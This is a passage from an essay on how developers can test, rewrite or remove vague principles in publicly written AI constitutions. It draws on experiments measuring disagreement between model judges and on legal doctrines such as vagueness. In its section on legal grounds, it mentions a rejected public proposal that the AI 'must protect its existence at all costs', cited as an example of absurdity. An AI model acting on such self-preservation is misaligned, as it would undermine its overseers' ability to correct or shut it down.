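$$D(s)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when all 12 verdicts match, 0.41 for a split of 11 to 1, 0.92 for 8 to 4, and 1 for an even split. The aim is to find the wording $C$ that solves

$$\min_{C}\Big[\max_{s} D_C(s)+\lambda\,\Omega(C)\Big]$$

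The first term is the disagreement on the worst case. The second, $\Omega(C)$, penalizes unwanted changes, such as straying far from the original text or becoming long or hard to read, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the best solution could be an unambiguous rule that nobody asked for.

In practice, He and colleagues minimised average disagreement over a set of hard cases, on each of which at least four of the 12 verdicts had gone against the rest. They tried two ways of producing revisions:

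- **Prompting:** a small model sees three hard cases and writes ten revisions, and the program keeps the one with the least disagreement. This repeats for up to ten rounds. The prompt asks the model to keep the rule's core intent, but the score includes no penalty for changing the text.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the small model trains on a reward that is 80 per cent consistency and 20 per cent closeness to the original text, measured character by character.

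The rules came from Anthropic's constitution rather than the public one, and were reworded from comparisons into the form "Your response must...". Of the 56 rules, He and colleagues revised the five with the most disagreement. They then tested the revisions on 5,000 conversations that they had not used for the rewriting, taken from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The table shortens some of the wording.

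| Original: the response must... | Best revision: the response must... | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, independence and reputation | not infringe upon them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
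| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

These are large improvements. If one verdict in 12 differed from the rest on every conversation, the score would be 0.413, and all five revisions ended far below that.

Part of the improvement may come from conversations that have nothing to do with the rule. For example, a literal reader could say that a recipe for lentil soup violates the original rule because it doesn't "discourage and oppose" torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose could say the recipe is fine. Under the revision, the recipe complies on either reading. But this does little to help a judge choose between two recipes, because both comply equally well. A revision can therefore reduce disagreement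 without giving the principle more influence.

Three of the five revisions also turned a demand into a prohibition. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that principles about what to avoid matched human choices less often than positive ones, so rewriting a principle to make it more consistent may reduce its agreement with human choices.

Seven people checked whether the revisions had kept the original meaning, scoring each one 1 (mostly preserved), 0 (unsure) or −1 (significantly changed). When one model had learned to revise all five rules, a majority accepted each revision. The rule on torture scored lowest, averaging 0.43, perhaps because the original requires opposing torture, while the revision only forbids approving of it. Revisions produced by prompting passed this check for only one of the five rules. Prompting turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for at least one "original,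 sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which interpreters can easily agree is present or absent.

Penalizing edits is also not enough to protect meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a principle while changing very few characters. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee faithfulness to the rulemaker's intent.

### Using different judges to find unclear wording

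Reading a rule 12 ways with one model can also miss wording on which different models disagree. He et al. gave the 56 rules to five open models with no reading strategy. On the rule about clearly recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than 85 per cent of conversations. Yet this rule was the most stable when a single model applied the 12 strategies. The rule on torture, which had produced different results across the strategies, caused comparatively little disagreement between models.

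The same experiment suggests that giving every judge the same reading strategy could help without changing the text. On the equality rule, the best strategy reduced average disagreement between the models from 0.81 to 0.55, though no strategy was best for every rule. This would keep the public's wording, but the developer would still be choosing what it means, and few voters would look at that choice.

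Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, use disagreement between models to find what needs rewriting. They work on content moderation at Cisco, where the rules define categories such as harassment. They compare models from different vendors because models from one family share biases and may misread a definition in the same way. When the models disagree about a conversation, an AI traces the problem to a section of the definition and drafts a correction. A person accepts, changes or rejects it, and the models then label the same conversations again to check that the correction worked and caused no problems elsewhere.

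With paragraph-length definitions, models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 WildChat conversations. With the detailed versions, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for most of the strongest models. GPT-5.4-nano still disagreed about ten times as often as the larger models, so better wording doesn't make a judge reliable if it is too weak to apply the definitions.

This much detail makes public participation harder, since the definition of harassment alone is more than 300 lines long. Berlin and Swanda also had people apply the definitions to a set of harmful requests. On non-violent crime, three people did not all agree on the label for 301 of every 1,000 items, compared with 84 for three language models. A text that models can apply consistently may be too long for voters to keep in mind. A public constitution probably has to stay short, with any extra detail in examples.

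### Legal grounds for striking a rule

Courts do not always try to repair a bad rule. He and colleagues describe three American doctrines for setting one aside, and suggest that AI constitutions could have counterparts:

- **Absurdity:** a court may disregard or modify a provision if applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse.
- **Irreconcilable conflict:** if two provisions adopted together truly contradict each other, neither has any effect.
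- **Vagueness:** a law must be clear enough to guide behaviour and prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this mostly to criminal laws.

The absurdity doctrine applies to few of the principles on the 2023 list. He et al. give the example of a proposal that the AI "must protect its existence at all costs", but that proposal never reached the final constitution.

True contradictions should also be rare after a vote. If 85 per cent of a group agrees with one principle and 85 per cent agrees with its opposite, at least 70 per cent must agree with both. Those people presumably see no contradiction, and it would be odd to drop both principles without asking them why. Tension is much more common, for instance between being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm, but that calls for setting priorities rather than removing either principle.

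Vagueness is the serious criticism. The phrases that He and colleagues single out as offering no clear guidance, "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable", do seem vague. The legal doctrine against vagueness exists partly to protect people from punishment without fair warning, which is not a concern for a language model. But it also exists to prevent arbitrary enforcement, and that purpose applies well here, because a model told to pick the "most acceptable" response will fall back on its own tendencies.

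Removing a principle for vagueness is also easier to defend than removing it for a low influence score, because anyone can read the text and argue about whether it is vague. Someone can then rewrite the principle more clearly, just as a legislature can pass a clearer law after a court strikes down a vague one.

### Three versions of "most acceptable"

"Choose the response that is most acceptable" is number 74 of the 75 public principles. It probably came from a single submission, since Huang and colleagues don't list it among the merged statements. It doesn't specify who should find the response acceptable or by what standard.

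Suppose a user asks whether it would be wrong to move their mother into a care home when they could look after her themselves. Response A answers no, explains why, and lists questions to ask a care home. Response B says that views of this duty differ between families and cultures, sets out the main considerations, and leaves the decision to the user. Both are polite. With no principle in its prompt, the judge picks A.

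| Choose the response... | Verdict | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| that the user is most likely to accept as an answer to the question | A | None, since the judge already prefers A |
| to which the fewest people, whatever their culture or religion, would seriously object | B | Flips it from A to B |
| that best follows ordinary standards of politeness | Neither | None, since both are polite |

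All three are fair readings of "acceptable", but training on them would produce different assistants. The version about the user favours an assistant that gives direct answers, even on matters of family duty. The version about objections favours one that avoids taking sides, which many people would welcome on this question but find maddening on others. The version about politeness leaves the judge to decide whether the assistant should take sides.

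Developers can't choose between these versions by measurement alone. On this pair, a developer who wants more influence would pick the version about objections, because only that one flips the label. A developer who wants more agreement with earlier annotators would pick the version about the user if those annotators liked direct answers. A developer who wants interpreters to agree might well pick politeness, which is probably the easiest to recognise. Each developer would be deciding how an assistant should treat a moral question, even though they could call the result a technical improvement.

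The value of a rewrite also depends on the other principles in the list. The public constitution already has principles favoring the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible" and the "most courteous" one. If "most acceptable" were rewritten as a principle about politeness, the random draw would select courtesy more often. The version about objections overlaps with the existing principles on impartiality but adds something to them. If the participants meant helpfulness or politeness, the developer can merge the principle with an existing one and lose very little.

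### Whether the sharper version keeps its support

The vague wording may be why the principle won. He et al. point out that ambiguous drafting helps to build consensus in legislatures, because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. Voters on Polis didn't bargain with each other, but vague wording could have raised agreement in the same way. If 90 per cent of each opinion group agreed with the vague statement, its group-aware consensus would be 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. If 85 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other agreed with the version about objections, its score would be 0.85 × 0.70, or about 0.60. That is below the 2023 threshold of 0.723, so this version would not have entered the constitution.

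A developer who adopts a rewritten principle may be adding something to the constitution that the public would have rejected. Leaving the principle vague has a similar problem, because the judge then picks a meaning that nobody voted for. He et al. add that ambiguity can be useful when circumstances are hard to foresee, but they think it is riskier in AI training than in law, where courts and agencies can correct a bad reading.

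In 2023 the researchers reworded every statement without holding another vote, so some editing is acceptable. "AI should be respectful" and "Choose the response that is most respectful" would probably get the same votes. A change needs more care if someone can produce a pair of responses that would divide the people who supported the original wording.

The easiest time to ask contributors for their reasons is when they submit a statement, with a question such as "What should the AI do differently because of this?" He et al. note that constitutional AI has no record like the debates and reports that help courts interpret a statute. Contributors' answers would begin to provide one, although a single answer often contains several ideas. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al.) used a model to split such statements into separate principles. One participant's short paragraph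 produced principles about being friendly, avoiding unethical responses and remembering the user's preferences. The contributor should check any principles the model extracts. Even then, the reason shows only what the contributor meant, not how other voters, who saw only the statement, understood it.

**Showing example responses** tests what voters mean. Huang and colleagues regret not showing participants examples of model behaviour, and warn that people may agree on a principle but not on how to implement it. *PolicyCraft* (2024), which presents a tool for writing policies collaboratively by discussing concrete cases, cites research suggesting that such discussion makes decisions more legitimate and helps people who disagree reach consensus. But the choice of examples can steer the result. People who see only the care-home question may favour the version about objections, while people who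 see a question about whether vaccines cause autism may want a plain answer. Participants should therefore see pairs of responses on several subjects, including some they suggest themselves.

The examples could also replace the rewrite. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes supplementing vague principles with human decisions on illustrative cases, drawn from a wide range of contexts and cultural backgrounds. A judge would read "most acceptable" together with, say, ten pairs that participants had decided. This keeps the words that won the vote and makes their meaning clearer, but the judge still has to generalise from ten cases to thousands.

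**A second vote** is the only one of these safeguards that gives the new wording its own public support. Participants should vote on each version separately, with the same scoring and threshold as in the first vote, and should be able to reject them all. If they could only choose between versions, one could win with 40 per cent of the vote. The vote could still favour the blandest version. For example, few people would vote against a principle about politeness, but it would change few labels if the judge already favours polite responses. Showing participants which labels each version would change gives them a reason to consider more than how pleasant it sounds.

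A second vote takes more effort than the other safeguards, and most principles won't need one. If the wording is clear and the problem is only with the judge or the prompts, there is no new wording to vote on.

### An order of decisions

A developer with a low-scoring principle can take these steps in order, stopping as soon as one of them explains the score:

| Step | What the developer does | When to stop |
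|---|---|---|
| 1. Check noise and overlap | Reruns the judge, then scores the principle alone and alongside similar ones | The principle has an effect after all, or shares its work with a near-duplicate |
| 2. Test on relevant prompts | Writes prompts on its subject and, if agreement was low, asks its supporters to choose between the answers | It changes labels there, or matches its supporters' choices |
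| 3. Try another judge | Uses capable models from other developers | The others follow the principle, so the first judge is at fault, or all of them already behave as it asks |
| 4. Rewrite | Drafts two or three clearer versions, with response pairs on which they differ | No stopping point, since the drafts need approval |
| 5. Return it to participants | Shows them the versions, the pairs and any recorded reasons, then holds a vote | A version reaches the original threshold |
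| 6. Consider removal | Asks participants whether to drop the principle | They vote to keep it |

The first three steps don't change the public's wording and require little beyond computing time. Rewriting comes after them because a developer who edits too early may distort a good sentence to suit a weak judge. If several capable judges interpret the principle differently, the wording is probably at fault, and the pairs they disagree on can guide the new drafts.

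A version that passes the vote should go through the first three steps again, but only once. Otherwise, the developer could keep rewriting until the public's principle became one the developer had wanted all along. If people support a clear version and it still changes no labels, the developer should publish that result and keep the principle for testing the finished model.

"Most acceptable" would probably reach the vote. If one rewritten version passes, the public has a better principle. If none does, supporters of the original principle had agreed on a word but not on what an assistant should do, so they can vote to remove it without giving up any agreement about the assistant's behavior.
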